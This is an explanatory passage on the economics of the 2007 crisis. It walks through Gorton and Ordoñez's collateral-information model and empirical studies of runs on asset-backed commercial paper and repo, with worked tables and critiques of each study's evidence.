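The example doesn't explain why a piece of news might do no harm in one year and cause a crisis in another. In *Collateral Crises*, Gorton and Ordoñez (2012) try to explain this with a model of a whole economy, in which firms borrow from households to fund projects. Households can't verify what a project has earned, so firms have to pledge land as collateral. The land is worthless unless there is oil under it, and a household can find out by paying to drill. The land is meant to represent mortgage securities used as collateral for repo.

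Let p be the perceived chance that the land is good, q the chance that the project succeeds, and K the size of the loan. If the project succeeds, the household gets its money back whatever is under the land. If the land is good, it provides enough to make up for a failed project. A household that lends without drilling loses its money only if the project fails and the land is also bad, so it doesn't inspect the land while

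(1 − p)(1 − q)K < cost of checking

The left side is the value of information for this loan. If it exceeds the cost of checking, a household could drill secretly, lend only against good land and pretend to know no more than anyone else.

Suppose a firm can invest up to 100 in a project that has a 90 percent chance of returning 1.3 for each unit invested. Good land is worth 150, and checking the land costs 1. The project returns 1.17 per unit on average, so a full loan creates an expected surplus of 17. If the firm accepts inspection, it gets the full 100 when the land is good and nothing when the land is bad, and it must pay for the check.

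| Perceived chance that the land is good | What checking would save on a loan of 100 | Largest loan without inspection | Expected surplus without inspection | Expected surplus with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 100 | 17 | 15.2 |
| 0.91 | 0.9 | 100 | 17 | 14.5 |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 83 | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 50 | 8.5 | 12.6 |

A fall in p from 0.95 to 0.91 leaves the loan unchanged, so someone watching only the amount of lending would see no sign of trouble. A further fall to 0.88 reduces the loan by a sixth. At 0.80 the firm could borrow only 50 without inspection, so it prefers to let the household drill. One firm in five then turns out to have bad land and gets no loan, although its project is as good as the others'.

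Lenders can also start to care about the land because they are worried about the project. When p is 0.91, a fall in q from 0.90 to 0.85 raises the value of information from 0.9 to 1.35, which is more than the cost of checking. The value rises because the household is now more likely to end up owning the land, even though the land itself hasn't changed. For an overnight loan to a healthy borrower, 1 − q is normally close to zero, which helps explain why the quality of collateral can seem irrelevant for so long.

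### Why the same news does more harm later

Gorton and Ordoñez next ask what happens if nobody checks for many years. In their model, everyone starts out knowing which land is good. In each period, some pieces change. People can see that a piece has changed, but they have to drill to find out whether it is now good or bad. If nobody drills, people know the quality of less and less land, and more and more of it looks average.

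This decay produces a credit boom. Owners of land known to be bad can't borrow. Once lenders can no longer tell that land from the rest, its owners can borrow as much as anyone, provided average land is probably good. More projects go ahead, so the economy produces more. Gorton and Ordoñez stress that nobody is being irrational, since drilling would cost each lender more than it saved.

The danger comes when some good land turns bad and nobody knows which. Suppose this happens to 10 percent of the good land. Land that everyone knew to be good now has a 90 percent chance of being good, while the chance for average land falls from 92 percent to less than 83 percent. If lenders require 87.5 percent for a full loan, only average land falls short. Few owners hold average land early in the boom, but almost all do later.

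In a January 2012 draft, Gorton and Ordoñez simulated 100 periods of such an economy. Each piece of land has a 10 percent chance of changing in any period, and land that changes becomes good 92 percent of the time. A project needs 7 and has a 60 percent chance of returning three times the investment. Good land is worth 15, and checking costs 0.35. With these values, lenders will make a full loan without checking only if the land has at least an 87.5 percent chance of being good. Shocks turn some of the good land bad in periods 5 and 50.

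A shock that turns 10 percent of the good land bad does more damage in period 50 than in period 5, while a 3 percent shock has no effect in either. Gorton and Ordoñez show this in a graph, and their parameters allow a rough calculation. By period 5, about 41 percent of the land has changed without anyone checking it, and the 10 percent shock reduces total consumption from about 15.3 to 14.8. By period 50, almost all of the land has changed unchecked. Consumption is higher before the shock, at about 15.6, but falls to 14.3. A favorable shock in period 30 makes no difference, because owners of average land can already borrow all they can use.

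Gorton and Ordoñez also tried a 9 percent shock and found that the economy recovered faster from the 10 percent shock. They attribute this to households inspecting land only after the larger shock. Owners whose land passed inspection could then borrow freely again, whereas after the smaller shock, owners of uninspected land could get only small loans until their land changed. The general argument is sound, but this comparison isn't reliable. With the parameters in the draft, households should start inspecting after a shock of about 8.8 percent, so both shocks should lead to inspection.

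In the simulation, if households always inspected land after it changed, consumption would stay at about 15.1. If they never checked, it would be up to 0.5 higher per period until the shock, then fall to about 0.8 below 15.1. Which is better depends on how often such shocks happen and how long recovery takes, so the simulation doesn't show that avoiding checks is a mistake.

Private lenders check too little in this model because they ignore the benefit to people who will borrow against the same land later. A planner who cared about future periods would inspect some land that private lenders don't. But Gorton and Ordoñez find that even a planner who expects a shock may prefer to enjoy the boom and accept the risk.

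This favorable view of the boom depends on assuming that firms with bad land have projects as good as any other firm's. Information therefore plays no part in choosing what to finance, as in Dang and colleagues' model, and Gorton and Ordoñez leave this gap for future research. A subprime mortgage was different because the house was both the collateral and what the loan paid for.

Their evidence for the decay of knowledge is indirect. If lenders lose track of which firms have good collateral, the returns on different firms' shares should become more alike during a boom. They compared this measure with the growth of credit or output in five overlapping periods of American history between 1823 and 2010, and the correlations went in the predicted direction in all five. But calm business conditions could also make share returns more alike. The October 2012 version of the paper has no section on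 this test. Chousakos, Gorton and Ordoñez find that a lack of information in credit markets eventually leads investors to produce more of it in stock markets, and that credit and output then slow before a recession.

### Why the switch is sharper for short-term debt

The debt in these models could have any maturity, but the runs of 2007 involved very short-term debt. Holmstrom argues that a short maturity makes debt safer to hold without checking while its collateral is ample, but more dangerous once the collateral barely covers the debt.

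Suppose a borrower owes 80. A check would show that the collateral is now worth 5 more or 5 less than lenders think, and the two results are equally likely. Its value could then move by up to 5 in either direction before a short-term loan is due, or by up to 30 before a long-term loan is due.

| What lenders think the collateral is worth | Value of information, short-term loan | Value of information, long-term loan |
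|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 2.19 | 1.46 |

The long-term lender always has some reason to check, and that reason grows slowly as the collateral loses value. The short-term lender has no reason to check when the collateral is worth 90, but at 75 she has more reason than the long-term lender. Her loan is due soon, so the collateral's current value largely determines whether she will get all her money back. The long-term lender learns less from the current value because it still has time to recover or fall further.

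An overnight lender can also act on her doubts the next morning by declining to renew the loan. If many lenders hear the same news and have similar cushions, they may all decline within a few days.

### How small was the shock of 2007?

Gorton and Ordoñez built their model because they believe a small shock caused a very large crisis. They quote the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's finding that only about 4 percent of the AAA subprime securities from 2005 to 2007 were "materially impaired" by the end of 2009, meaning they had suffered losses or were about to. The figure for Alt-A securities, whose loans ranked between prime and subprime, was about 10 percent. They also cite Park's 2011 calculation that $1.9 trillion of AAA subprime bonds issued from 2004 to 2007 had lost 0.17 percent of their principal, or about $3.2 billion, by February 2011. Yet Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal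 Reserve during the crisis, told the Commission that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

The October 2012 version of the paper adds later estimates that subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 had lost 1.02 percent by December 2011, and prime ones 4.01 percent. These estimates aren't directly comparable with Park's, because they cover only the worst year of issuance and Gorton and Ordoñez don't say the figures are limited to AAA bonds. Gorton and Ordoñez also warned that the final losses would not be known for some years.

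Losses on AAA bonds are a poor measure of what other investors faced. Mortgage losses that barely touched the AAA tranches could have wiped out holders of mezzanine tranches, such as Cheyne and the CDOs. It also takes years to foreclose on a house and record the loss, and by 2011 the government had spent heavily to support the financial system. A low loss in 2011 therefore doesn't prove that a lender was wrong to be frightened in August 2007.

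In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, a small shock can cause a crisis only if lenders are already close to the point at which they start checking. In their simulation, a shock that turned 4 percent of the good land bad would do nothing, since average land would still have an 88 percent chance of being good. The parameters are only illustrative, so this doesn't refute their account of 2007. But a long boom in their model only increases the amount of land that a shock can affect, and doesn't bring average land any closer to the point at which lenders check. We can't tell from figures for eventual losses how close lenders were to that point in the summer of 2007.

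## What happened to asset-backed commercial paper in 2007?

Trading records show whose notes lenders stopped buying and when, but not how close the lenders came to investigating. Bad news about subprime mortgages had been public for months by the time they stopped.

New Century, whose mortgages backed the Citigroup deal, filed for bankruptcy on April 2, 2007. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns had borrowed heavily to buy subprime securities, and in June they couldn't meet their lenders' demands for more collateral. Bear Stearns lent one of them money, but both filed for bankruptcy on July 31, so accounts of the crisis, including Holmstrom's, date the funds' collapse to both June and July.

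The next casualty was IKB, a midsized German bank that sponsored a commercial paper program called Rhineland Funding. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) lists Rhineland among the ten largest programs at the start of 2007, with $16.7 billion of notes outstanding and a portfolio made up almost entirely of CDOs and similar securities. IKB had promised to lend to Rhineland if investors stopped buying its notes, but it couldn't afford to. On July 30 IKB announced a rescue by its largest shareholder, the state-owned bank KfW.

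None of this had much effect on the ABCP market as a whole. The amount of paper outstanding rose slightly in July, and overnight notes still paid only 6 basis points more than the Federal Reserve's target rate. In a report that month, Moody's called structured investment vehicles (SIVs) "An Oasis of Calm in the Subprime Maelstrom."

### August to December

American Home Mortgage, a nonbank lender, declared bankruptcy on August 6. Its ABCP program, Broadhollow, used its option to repay investors late, and so did two other mortgage programs that day. The contract had set the interest rate for the delay in advance, and market rates were soon well above it.

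On Thursday, August 9, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities. The bank said market conditions had made it "impossible to value certain assets fairly regardless of their quality or credit rating." For investors who relied on ratings, this was worse than news of a loss. Acharya and colleagues report that the extra interest on overnight ABCP jumped from 10 to 150 basis points within a day of the announcement. Central banks began lending heavily to banks, but overnight ABCP rates in the United States still rose above 6 percent on August 10.

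Canada's ABCP market seized up on August 14. Two days later Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, drew on its credit lines. Two SIVs defaulted on their notes on August 22 and 23. Cheyne's SIV, which held the dollar we followed from a money fund to a house, drew on its credit lines on August 30 and defaulted on October 17. A money fund holding overnight Cheyne notes in early August could have had its cash back the next morning, but one still holding notes in mid-October could not count on being paid on time. An SIV connected with IKB defaulted on October 18.

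The ABCP market shrank by about $190 billion in August and by another $160 billion before the end of the year, a fall of 30 percent in five months, according to Covitz and colleagues. Other studies report a larger fall. *Dynamic debt runs and financial fragility* (Schroth, Suarez and Taylor, 2014) puts it at $370 billion, and Acharya and colleagues describe a fall from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. The decline varied widely across types of program. The spread in the table is the interest rate on overnight notes minus the Federal Reserve's target rate, in basis points.

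| Type of program | Notes outstanding, end of July ($ billion) | End of December ($ billion) | Fall | Average spread, August | Average spread, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-seller | 525 | 469 | 11% | 44 | 41 |
| Single-seller, non-mortgage | 126 | 51 | 60% | n/a | n/a |
| Single-seller, mortgage | 23 | 2 | 91% | 76 | 192 |
| Securities arbitrage | 148 | 102 | 31% | 47 | 69 |
| SIV | 84 | 15 | 82% | 44 | 111 |
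| CDO | 47 | 27 | 43% | 51 | 75 |
| Hybrid and unclassified | 210 | 151 | 28% | 55 | 53 |
| Whole market | 1,163 | 816 | 30% | 47 | 53 |

In August, SIVs and multi-seller programs paid the same spread, although SIVs held mortgage securities and multi-seller programs had no subprime exposure. By December, SIVs were paying nearly three times as much. (The spreads cover only programs that could still sell notes, so the weakest SIVs had already dropped out of the average.)

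Prices moved in a day, but the amount of paper outstanding fell more slowly because lenders who wanted out had to wait for their notes to mature. Mortgage single-seller programs shrank from $23 billion to $4 billion in August. SIVs still had $70 billion outstanding at the end of August and $49 billion a month later.

Lenders who stayed also protected themselves by lending for shorter periods. Notes of less than 10 days made up 66 percent of new issues before August and 82 percent in August and September. This makes sense for each lender, but the program then has to find new money more often. A program with 30-day notes spread evenly over the month has to replace about a thirtieth of its debt each day, compared with a fifth if all its notes run for five days.

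### Counting the runs

Covitz and colleagues looked for programs that needed to sell notes and sold none, because a program can shrink without a run if it needs less money. They had sales records for about 350 programs and weekly data on how much of each program's paper was about to mature. They define a run as starting in a week when more than 10 percent of a program's outstanding paper comes due and it issues nothing, and lasting until the program issues again.

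Suppose a program has $4 billion of notes outstanding and $500 million come due this week. It is in a run if it sells no new notes, but not if it sells just $1 million, even though that replaces almost none of the maturing paper. The definition therefore misses some programs in serious trouble. It could also include healthy programs that found cheaper funding elsewhere. Covitz and colleagues checked for this second problem by looking at prices. They found that the types of program most likely to be in a run also had to pay the most when they did sell notes, as we would expect if lenders were turning them away.

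Before August, fewer than 5 percent of programs met the definition of a run in any week. In the *Journal of Finance* version of the study, Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2013) report that one-third of programs had experienced a run within weeks of the start of the crisis. In the 2009 draft, they count more than 120 programs in a run at the end of the year, or about 40 percent of the 303 for which they had full information.

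Programs that lost their lenders in August generally never got them back. Between January and July, a program in a run usually had a 20 to 50 percent chance of selling notes again in any given week, so a typical interruption would have lasted two to five weeks. Some of these early cases probably weren't real runs. The weekly chance fell below 10 percent in early August and was close to zero by the end of the year.

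Most programs, however, never met the definition of a run. The flight was also limited to one part of the money market in 2007. Companies that issued ordinary commercial paper did not suffer runs that year, and savers did not withdraw unusual amounts from money funds. Both happened in the fall of 2008. The lenders who fled in August 2007 were mostly professional fund managers whose own customers were still calm.

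### Did lenders flee from everyone?

If lenders stopped lending only to programs with bad mortgages or weak backing, the runs would look like a sensible but abrupt response to news. Covitz and colleagues call a run indiscriminate if the program's own risks don't explain it. For example, a lender might refuse to renew a sound program's notes because she expects other lenders to refuse.

To separate the two, they estimated how the chance of being in a run depended on a program's type, its sponsor, its rating and whether it could delay repayment, with a separate term for each week. If a program in the last week of August was more likely to be in a run than one with identical traits in the first week, the measured traits can't explain the difference, so something about that week must.

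The weekly terms date the start of the runs to the week that began on August 9. In the week of Broadhollow's late repayment, a program was about 3 percentage points more likely to be in a run than a similar program the week before, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The difference from the first week of August was 11 points in the week of August 9, 18 points a week later and 25 points at the end of the month. The weekly terms stayed large in September, but from October most of them were no longer statistically significant. Covitz and colleagues conclude that runs were partly indiscriminate for the first several weeks and then became selective.

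The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. The weekly terms averaged about 20 points in September, 14 in October and 19 in November, so they did not shrink much. They lost statistical significance largely because the estimates became less precise. But old runs alone could have kept the later figures high, because the calculation counts every program in a run, including one whose run began in August, and hardly any programs recovered. The figures therefore don't show that lenders were still fleeing indiscriminately in November.

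A different test gives better evidence that lenders became more selective. Covitz and colleagues measured how much paper had defaulted or been extended past its due date, both in the whole market and among programs of the same type. In August and September, trouble anywhere in the market made runs more likely, and trouble among programs of the same type had no detectable additional effect. From October, only trouble among programs of the same type had a detectable effect. Lenders first treated a failure as bad news about all ABCP, and later as bad news about similar programs.

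Investors had little experience to guide them, because no ABCP program had defaulted between 2001 and July 2007. Two defaulted in August and three more by December. An investor who knew only that her notes had the top rating could not tell whether those defaults mattered to her.

Covitz and colleagues also consider investors who understood their programs well. A bank could honor its promise to one program, but perhaps not to all of them at once, and the private banking system could hardly have supported a market of $1.2 trillion. So a lender might leave a sound program because other programs were likely to use up its sponsor's cash. To test this, the researchers replaced the weekly terms with market-wide measures of stress. After allowing for each program's traits, they found that runs in August and September became more likely when banks charged one another more for loans. An index of subprime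 securities did not have the expected relationship with runs. This suggests that lenders who fled sound programs were worried about the banks, or about each other, rather than about further falls in mortgage prices.

"Indiscriminate" may be slightly too strong, though, because it covers whatever the measured traits can't explain, and those traits are coarse. The data show whether a program was an SIV or a multi-seller, for instance, but not which bonds it held. Some lenders may have had reasons that don't appear in the records. By comparison, when the railroad Penn Central collapsed in 1970, it defaulted on about $80 million of ordinary commercial paper, and investors then refused to renew large amounts of paper from unrelated companies. Those investors at least knew that the other companies weren't Penn Central, while many ABCP investors knew less than that about their programs' assets.

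### Why SIVs suffered more than securities-arbitrage programs

SIVs and securities-arbitrage programs held very similar assets. Moody's estimated that highly rated mortgage securities without government backing made up about a quarter of SIVs' assets and about 27 percent of securities-arbitrage programs' assets. Neither generally disclosed its individual holdings. If lenders had cared only about mortgages or secrecy, they should have treated the two alike.

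The next table shows how much each trait changed a program's chance of being in a run, in percentage points. It compares each type of program with otherwise similar hybrid and unclassified programs. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Trait | August | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIV | +27 | +20 | +37 | +49 | +57 |
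| Securities arbitrage | (−6) | −20 | −17 | (−14) | (−9) |
| Mortgage single-seller | (+29) | (+32) | (+28) | +37 | +45 |
| Multi-seller | (−9) | −15 | −13 | −14 | (−10) |
| Can delay repayment | +35 | +41 | +43 | +45 | +49 |
| Rating below the top grade | +46 | +49 | +30 | +37 | +53 |

Covitz and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to the credit lines. Suppose both programs own a bond that will probably pay 100 in a few years but would sell for only 85 today. If lenders leave the securities-arbitrage program, its sponsoring bank lends it the money to repay them, and it doesn't have to sell the bond. An SIV without enough credit has to sell for 85. Junior debt supplied only about 9 percent of SIVs' funding, so a 15 percent loss on the whole portfolio would wipe out the junior debt that protects the other lenders. Lenders to the SIV therefore have to consider what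 its assets would sell for today, while lenders to the other program mostly need to judge whether the bank is sound.

Securities-arbitrage programs shrank by almost a third. Lenders lent less to these programs as a group, but the programs were less likely than others to lose all their lenders.

Non-mortgage single-seller programs are an even better test of what frightened investors. They held credit card debt, car loans and similar assets, yet their outstanding notes fell by 60 percent. Most single-seller programs had the option to delay repayment. Once Covitz and colleagues control for that option, lenders were not noticeably more likely to run on these programs than on hybrid ones. Money funds seem to have feared late payment almost as much as loss. Investigating the credit card debts would not have removed that worry, because even a program with good assets might choose to pay late.

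### What made a program fragile

Covitz and colleagues could not observe how much debt a program had relative to its assets, or what those assets would fetch in a quick sale. Schroth and colleagues estimated both. They built a mathematical model of a program, extending earlier work by He and Xiong, and chose the values that made simulated programs match the behavior of real ones as closely as possible.

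In the model, many lenders hold notes that mature at different times, while the program's assets pay off much later. When a lender's notes mature, she decides whether to renew. She has to consider whether later lenders will renew, because the program could fail before her new notes mature. If it fails, it sells its assets at a discount and the lenders share the proceeds in proportion to what it owes them.

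Schroth and colleagues add that a worried lender can demand a higher yield instead of leaving at once, which harms the other lenders. Suppose a program has assets worth 95 and owes 9 to each of ten lenders, for a total of 90. One loan matures, and the lender renews it only after the program promises her 10, so the program now owes 91. If it fails and its assets bring in 80, she gets 8.79 and each of the others gets 7.91. Without the new promise, each lender would have received 8. If all ten lenders renew on her terms, the program owes 100 and can't cover its debts, even though its assets are still worth 95.

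Lenders who expect this ask for a higher yield even sooner, which makes the debt grow faster. Schroth and colleagues call this dilution risk. With He and Xiong's figures, it made runs between 1.3 and 51 times as likely as when yields were fixed. In the data, the spreads that programs paid rose about tenfold before a run, so a high yield was a warning that lenders might soon stop lending. Dang and colleagues expect suspicious lenders to lend less rather than charge more, but in the ABCP market yields rose and lending fell.

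Late in a simulated crisis, a program had a 70 percent chance of a run within three months. Schroth and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Raising the price the assets would fetch in a forced sale from 92.0 to 92.9 percent of their fair value reduced the chance to 39 percent. Reducing the program's leverage from 91.4 to 90.4 percent had almost the same effect. Any other single change would have had to be much larger to help as much: assets 40 percent less volatile or maturing 98 percent sooner, notes lasting nearly three times as long, or a guarantee lasting about five times as long.

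The first two changes have large effects because the lenders had so little margin to begin with. Assets worth 100 would bring in 92.0 in a forced sale, and the program owed 91.4, which left a margin of only 0.6. Either change increases it to about 1.5.

The two studies compare different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Covitz and colleagues' finding that backing mattered a great deal. Going from an SIV's partial arrangements to a full credit line could easily be a bigger change than making a guarantee last five times as long. We also can't tell from the percentages which change is easiest to make, and Schroth and colleagues don't estimate what any of them would cost.

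The model by Schroth and colleagues accounts for 73 percent of the fall in outstanding ABCP. It matches programs with weak guarantees fairly well but predicts too many runs on programs with strong ones. It also assumes that every lender always knows what the assets are worth. Since the model reproduces much of what happened under that assumption, the pattern of runs alone isn't enough to establish that lenders had suddenly begun to worry about hidden information. Schroth and colleagues also say that their exercise doesn't show that lenders' fear of one another, rather than some other mechanism, caused the runs.

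### Who lost the money

Most of the lenders who fled would have been repaid anyway. Acharya and colleagues searched Moody's announcements for every program that defaulted between July 2007 and December 2008, and found that the defaults involved only 2.5 percent of the ABCP outstanding in July 2007. (Covitz and colleagues report 4 percent by December 2007. The two figures are compatible if the second is a share of the much smaller market at the end of the year.)

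The reason was the sponsors' guarantees, which Acharya and colleagues divide into four kinds, covering $1.24 trillion of notes at the start of 2007. The strongest, the credit guarantee, required the sponsor to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and covered 13 percent of the notes. Liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent. Guarantees for programs that could delay repayment covered 19 percent, and those for structured investment vehicles (SIVs) covered 7 percent.

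Formally, a liquidity guarantee protected investors only against a shortage of cash. The sponsor had to repay maturing notes unless the assets were in default. But contracts usually defined default by criteria that were slow to be met, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments past some threshold. The median outstanding note had only 28 days left to maturity, so an investor who heard bad news could decline to renew and collect from the sponsor long before the assets officially defaulted. No investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money during the run.

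Regulators nevertheless treated these guarantees as much less risky than credit guarantees. An American rule of July 2004 required only a tenth of the capital that a bank would have needed for the same assets on its own books. If a loan on its books required $8 of capital, a bank could instead put the loan in a program, guarantee the notes and hold 80 cents. Large banks with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with these guarantees, but not more of the kinds that saved no capital. Acharya and colleagues infer that avoiding capital requirements was an important motive. Arteta, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Revenge of the Steamroller*, also find signs that managers took risks their shareholders might not have wanted, and that government ownership or control of banks encouraged sponsorship.

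By the start of 2007, Citigroup's programs had $92.7 billion of notes outstanding, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $90.9 billion. The programs of ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had more than twice its core capital. In the three days around August 9, 2007, a bank whose programs were as large as its equity lost 1.1 percent more of its stock market value than a bank with no programs. Over a month, it lost 2.3 percent more.

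Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion on the programs' assets. They assumed that the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value, so the estimate is less certain than the finding about who was repaid.

Narrower guarantees could leave investors unable to get their money back on time, as happened in Canada. Canada's non-bank programs, sponsored by independent finance companies, relied on banks for backup credit. Many of the agreements required a bank to lend only in a general market disruption, and some banks denied that there was one. Covitz and colleagues note that some Canadian agreements were apparently more limited than American ones. On August 16, banks and large investors agreed to a standstill that froze about C$32 billion of notes. Investors who had bought short-term paper waited until January 2009 to exchange it for new notes, most of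 which would not mature for years.

American investors had some reason to run, even though their guarantees held. IKB needed a rescue within days of the first serious doubts about its program, and nobody could be sure in August that larger sponsors would do better. Leaving also cost little. At the average August spread, a fund that declined to renew a $100 million overnight note gave up about $1,300 of extra interest. In return, it didn't have to find out whether the program was sound or risk having to explain a late payment to its customers.

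The sponsors had to find the cash instead. Acharya, Afonso and Kovner found in *How Do Global Banks Scramble for Liquidity?* (2013) that American banks took in more deposits and borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored system that lends to its members. Foreign banks had less access to either source, so they lent less to other banks overnight and later borrowed from the Federal Reserve. ABCP programs had also been important buyers of new AAA mortgage securities. Once the programs stopped buying, banks found it harder to sell the loans they had already made, just as they were taking back the programs' old assets.

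## Was there also a run on repo?

In the ABCP market, a worried lender let her notes mature and took back all her money. A repo lender can also take back only part of it, by asking for a larger haircut when the loan is renewed. Suppose a dealer, a firm that trades securities on its own account, owns bonds worth $100 and finances them with overnight repo loans.

| Haircut | What the dealer can borrow | What it must pay itself | Bonds it could hold with only $2 of its own |
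|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $98 | $2 | $100 |
| 20% | $80 | $20 | $10 |
| 45% | $55 | $45 | $4.44 |

If the haircut rises from 2 to 20 percent, the dealer owes $98 in the morning but can borrow only $80, so it has to find $18 that day. If the haircut then rises to 45 percent, it has to find another $25. For the dealer, this is like depositors withdrawing $18 and then $25, even though every lender has renewed and the bonds haven't lost any value.

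A dealer that sells bonds keeps only part of the proceeds, because each bond is also collateral for a loan. At a 20 percent haircut, a dealer that sells $1 of bonds must repay 80 cents of borrowing and keeps 20 cents. A dealer with nothing beyond its original $2 would have to sell $90 of its bonds. If other dealers were selling too and the price fell by 2 percent before it could sell, it would lose the whole $2.

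In *Haircuts*, Gorton and Metrick apply the same arithmetic to the whole market. If borrowers finance $10 trillion of bonds at a zero haircut and the average haircut then rises to 20 percent, they are $2 trillion short. Gorton and Metrick believe something like this turned trouble in subprime mortgages into a crisis of the whole banking system. Other researchers, who measured how much money repo lenders withdrew, think the run was much smaller.

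### One dealer's haircuts

The main evidence for a large run comes from *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012), which uses the records of the large, unnamed dealer whose haircuts were all zero before the crisis. The records cover its trades with other highly regarded dealers, in two classes of corporate bonds and seven classes of securitized bonds.

| Collateral | Average haircut, second half of 2007 | Average haircut, 2008 and January 2009 |
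|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds (both classes) | 0% | 0.9% |
| Car loan, credit card and student loan securities, rated A to AAA | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Prime and commercial mortgage securities, rated AA to AAA | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| Prime and commercial mortgage securities, rated below AA | 3.7% | 18.6% |
| Securitized corporate loans, rated AA to AAA | 1.8% | 18.7% |
| CDOs, rated AA to AAA | 8.3% | 53.5% |
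| CDOs and securitized corporate loans without public prices | 10.5% | 57.3% |
| Subprime securities, and others without public prices | 7.7% | 68.0% |
| Average of the nine classes | 3.9% | 27.2% |

The average haircut reached nearly 50 percent in late 2008. This is the best-known number in the debate, but it depends heavily on how Gorton and Metrick built their index. They count a class that the market no longer accepted as having a haircut of 100 percent. The last three classes in the table, all of which contained subprime mortgages, reached that point and together added 33 points to the average. The other six classes had an average haircut of about 11 percent in 2008. Gorton and Metrick weighted every class equally because nobody knows how much of each served as collateral, and their index leaves out Treasury bonds. So the $2 trillion shortfall illustrates how a run on repo works, but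 it isn't an estimate of how much lenders withdrew.

Haircuts did rise on bonds unrelated to subprime mortgages. In *Haircuts*, Gorton and Metrick report that they peaked at 20 percent for these securitized bonds, compared with 2.5 percent for corporate bonds. They compare the lenders to shoppers who avoid bagged lettuce after a warning about bagged spinach. They also note that haircuts rose in a long series of steps instead of one jump, so these lenders seem to have withdrawn more gradually than the lenders who stopped buying ABCP in August 2007.

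### From mortgages to credit cards

The same data set includes 392 series of prices for bonds and related contracts, which show how far the trouble spread. In the first half of 2007, AAA bonds backed by credit card debt paid slightly less interest than banks paid one another for unsecured loans. In 2008 they paid an average of 1.85 percentage points more, and as much as 5.5 points more, although credit card debt has no direct connection with housing.

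Investors might have been reacting to news about subprime mortgages or to doubts about the banks. Gorton and Metrick tested both explanations. They measured subprime news with an index of the cost of insuring risky subprime bonds. They measured doubts about banks with the gap between the interest rate on three-month unsecured loans between banks and the average overnight rate traders expected over the same three months. A bank can fund a three-month loan by borrowing overnight every day, so the two rates should be nearly equal if banks aren't worried about being repaid.

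The gap between the two interest rates was about 8 basis points in the first half of 2007. It reached 40 on August 9, the day BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from its funds, and 96 a month later. After Lehman Brothers, one of the largest dealers, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, the gap reached as much as 364. The subprime index had moved earlier. The cost of insurance more than doubled in July 2007, while the gap had barely widened by July 26.

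Of the 392 series, 176 were for American securitized products unrelated to subprime. For 117 of these, the interest investors demanded tended to rise in weeks when the interbank gap widened, a relationship statistically significant at the 10 percent level. The subprime index predicted changes no better than noise. Covitz and colleagues found something similar for the ABCP runs of August and September 2007. Both results suggest that the trouble spread beyond mortgages because investors doubted the banks.

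The interbank gap can also widen because cash is scarce, even if nobody expects a bank to fail. Gorton and Metrick therefore split the gap into a part that reflected bank risk and a remainder, using a measure of the difference between what risky and safe banks paid to borrow. They could do this only for the period up to April 2008. The bank-risk part was significant at the 5 percent level for 66 of the 176 series, and the remainder for only four.

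We learn more from these tests about bond prices than about haircuts. In all five classes of collateral that Gorton and Metrick could test, repo interest rates rose with the interbank gap but haircuts did not. In three of the five, haircuts were related to how much the bonds' yields moved over the next four weeks. Gorton and Metrick use this movement as a stand-in for the volatility lenders expected, though lenders could not yet have seen it. Gorton and Metrick suspect that a run on repo requires both doubts about borrowers and uncertainty about collateral. This fits Gorton and Ordoñez's model, in which a lender needs to know about the land only because the project might fail. But all of this happened at once, and Gorton and Metrick admit they can't separate the causes.

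### How much money did outside lenders withdraw?

Haircuts are loan terms and don't show how much lending took place. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) measured the amounts in *Sizing Up Repo*, using about 16,000 repos from the quarterly filings of the 20 largest groups of money funds. They added survey data on securities lenders, which lend securities to short-sellers and reinvest the cash they receive as a guarantee.

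Most of this was tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender, holds the collateral and checks that there is enough of it. Money funds like this arrangement because they may not be equipped to value and handle bonds themselves. Dealers usually lend to one another and to hedge funds through bilateral repo, which has no clearing bank. The haircuts that Gorton and Metrick collected come from trades between dealers.

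In mid-2007, $5.2 trillion of American securitized bonds had no government backing. Money funds and securities lenders financed only $196 billion of them, or about 4 percent, through repo. ABCP financed 23 percent, and the same lenders owned another 14 percent directly. Most of the collateral that money funds accepted in repo was Treasury bonds and bonds backed by government agencies.

By the first quarter of 2009, only about $14 billion of the $196 billion was left, which looks like a run on this kind of collateral. But this $182 billion drop was much smaller than the $662 billion fall in ABCP outstanding between mid-2007 and mid-2009. These lenders also increased their repo lending against securitized bonds until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, seven months after the ABCP runs began. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that a run on repo was not central to the overall loss of short-term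 funding.

The $196 billion is partly an estimate. Securities lenders supplied $165 billion of it, but the survey combined their repo against securitized bonds with their repo against corporate bonds. The researchers assumed the split was the same as in the securities these lenders owned directly.

A small run can still do a lot of damage if it hits a few important firms. The withdrawals fell mainly on Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. In slides on an earlier draft, Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimated that the contraction equaled about half of these firms' repo funding. The dealers that relied most on private collateral also borrowed the most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues caution that relying on such collateral may have been a symptom of weakness rather than its cause, since a dealer with little capital might have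 had trouble borrowing in other ways.

### Stable haircuts and sudden exits

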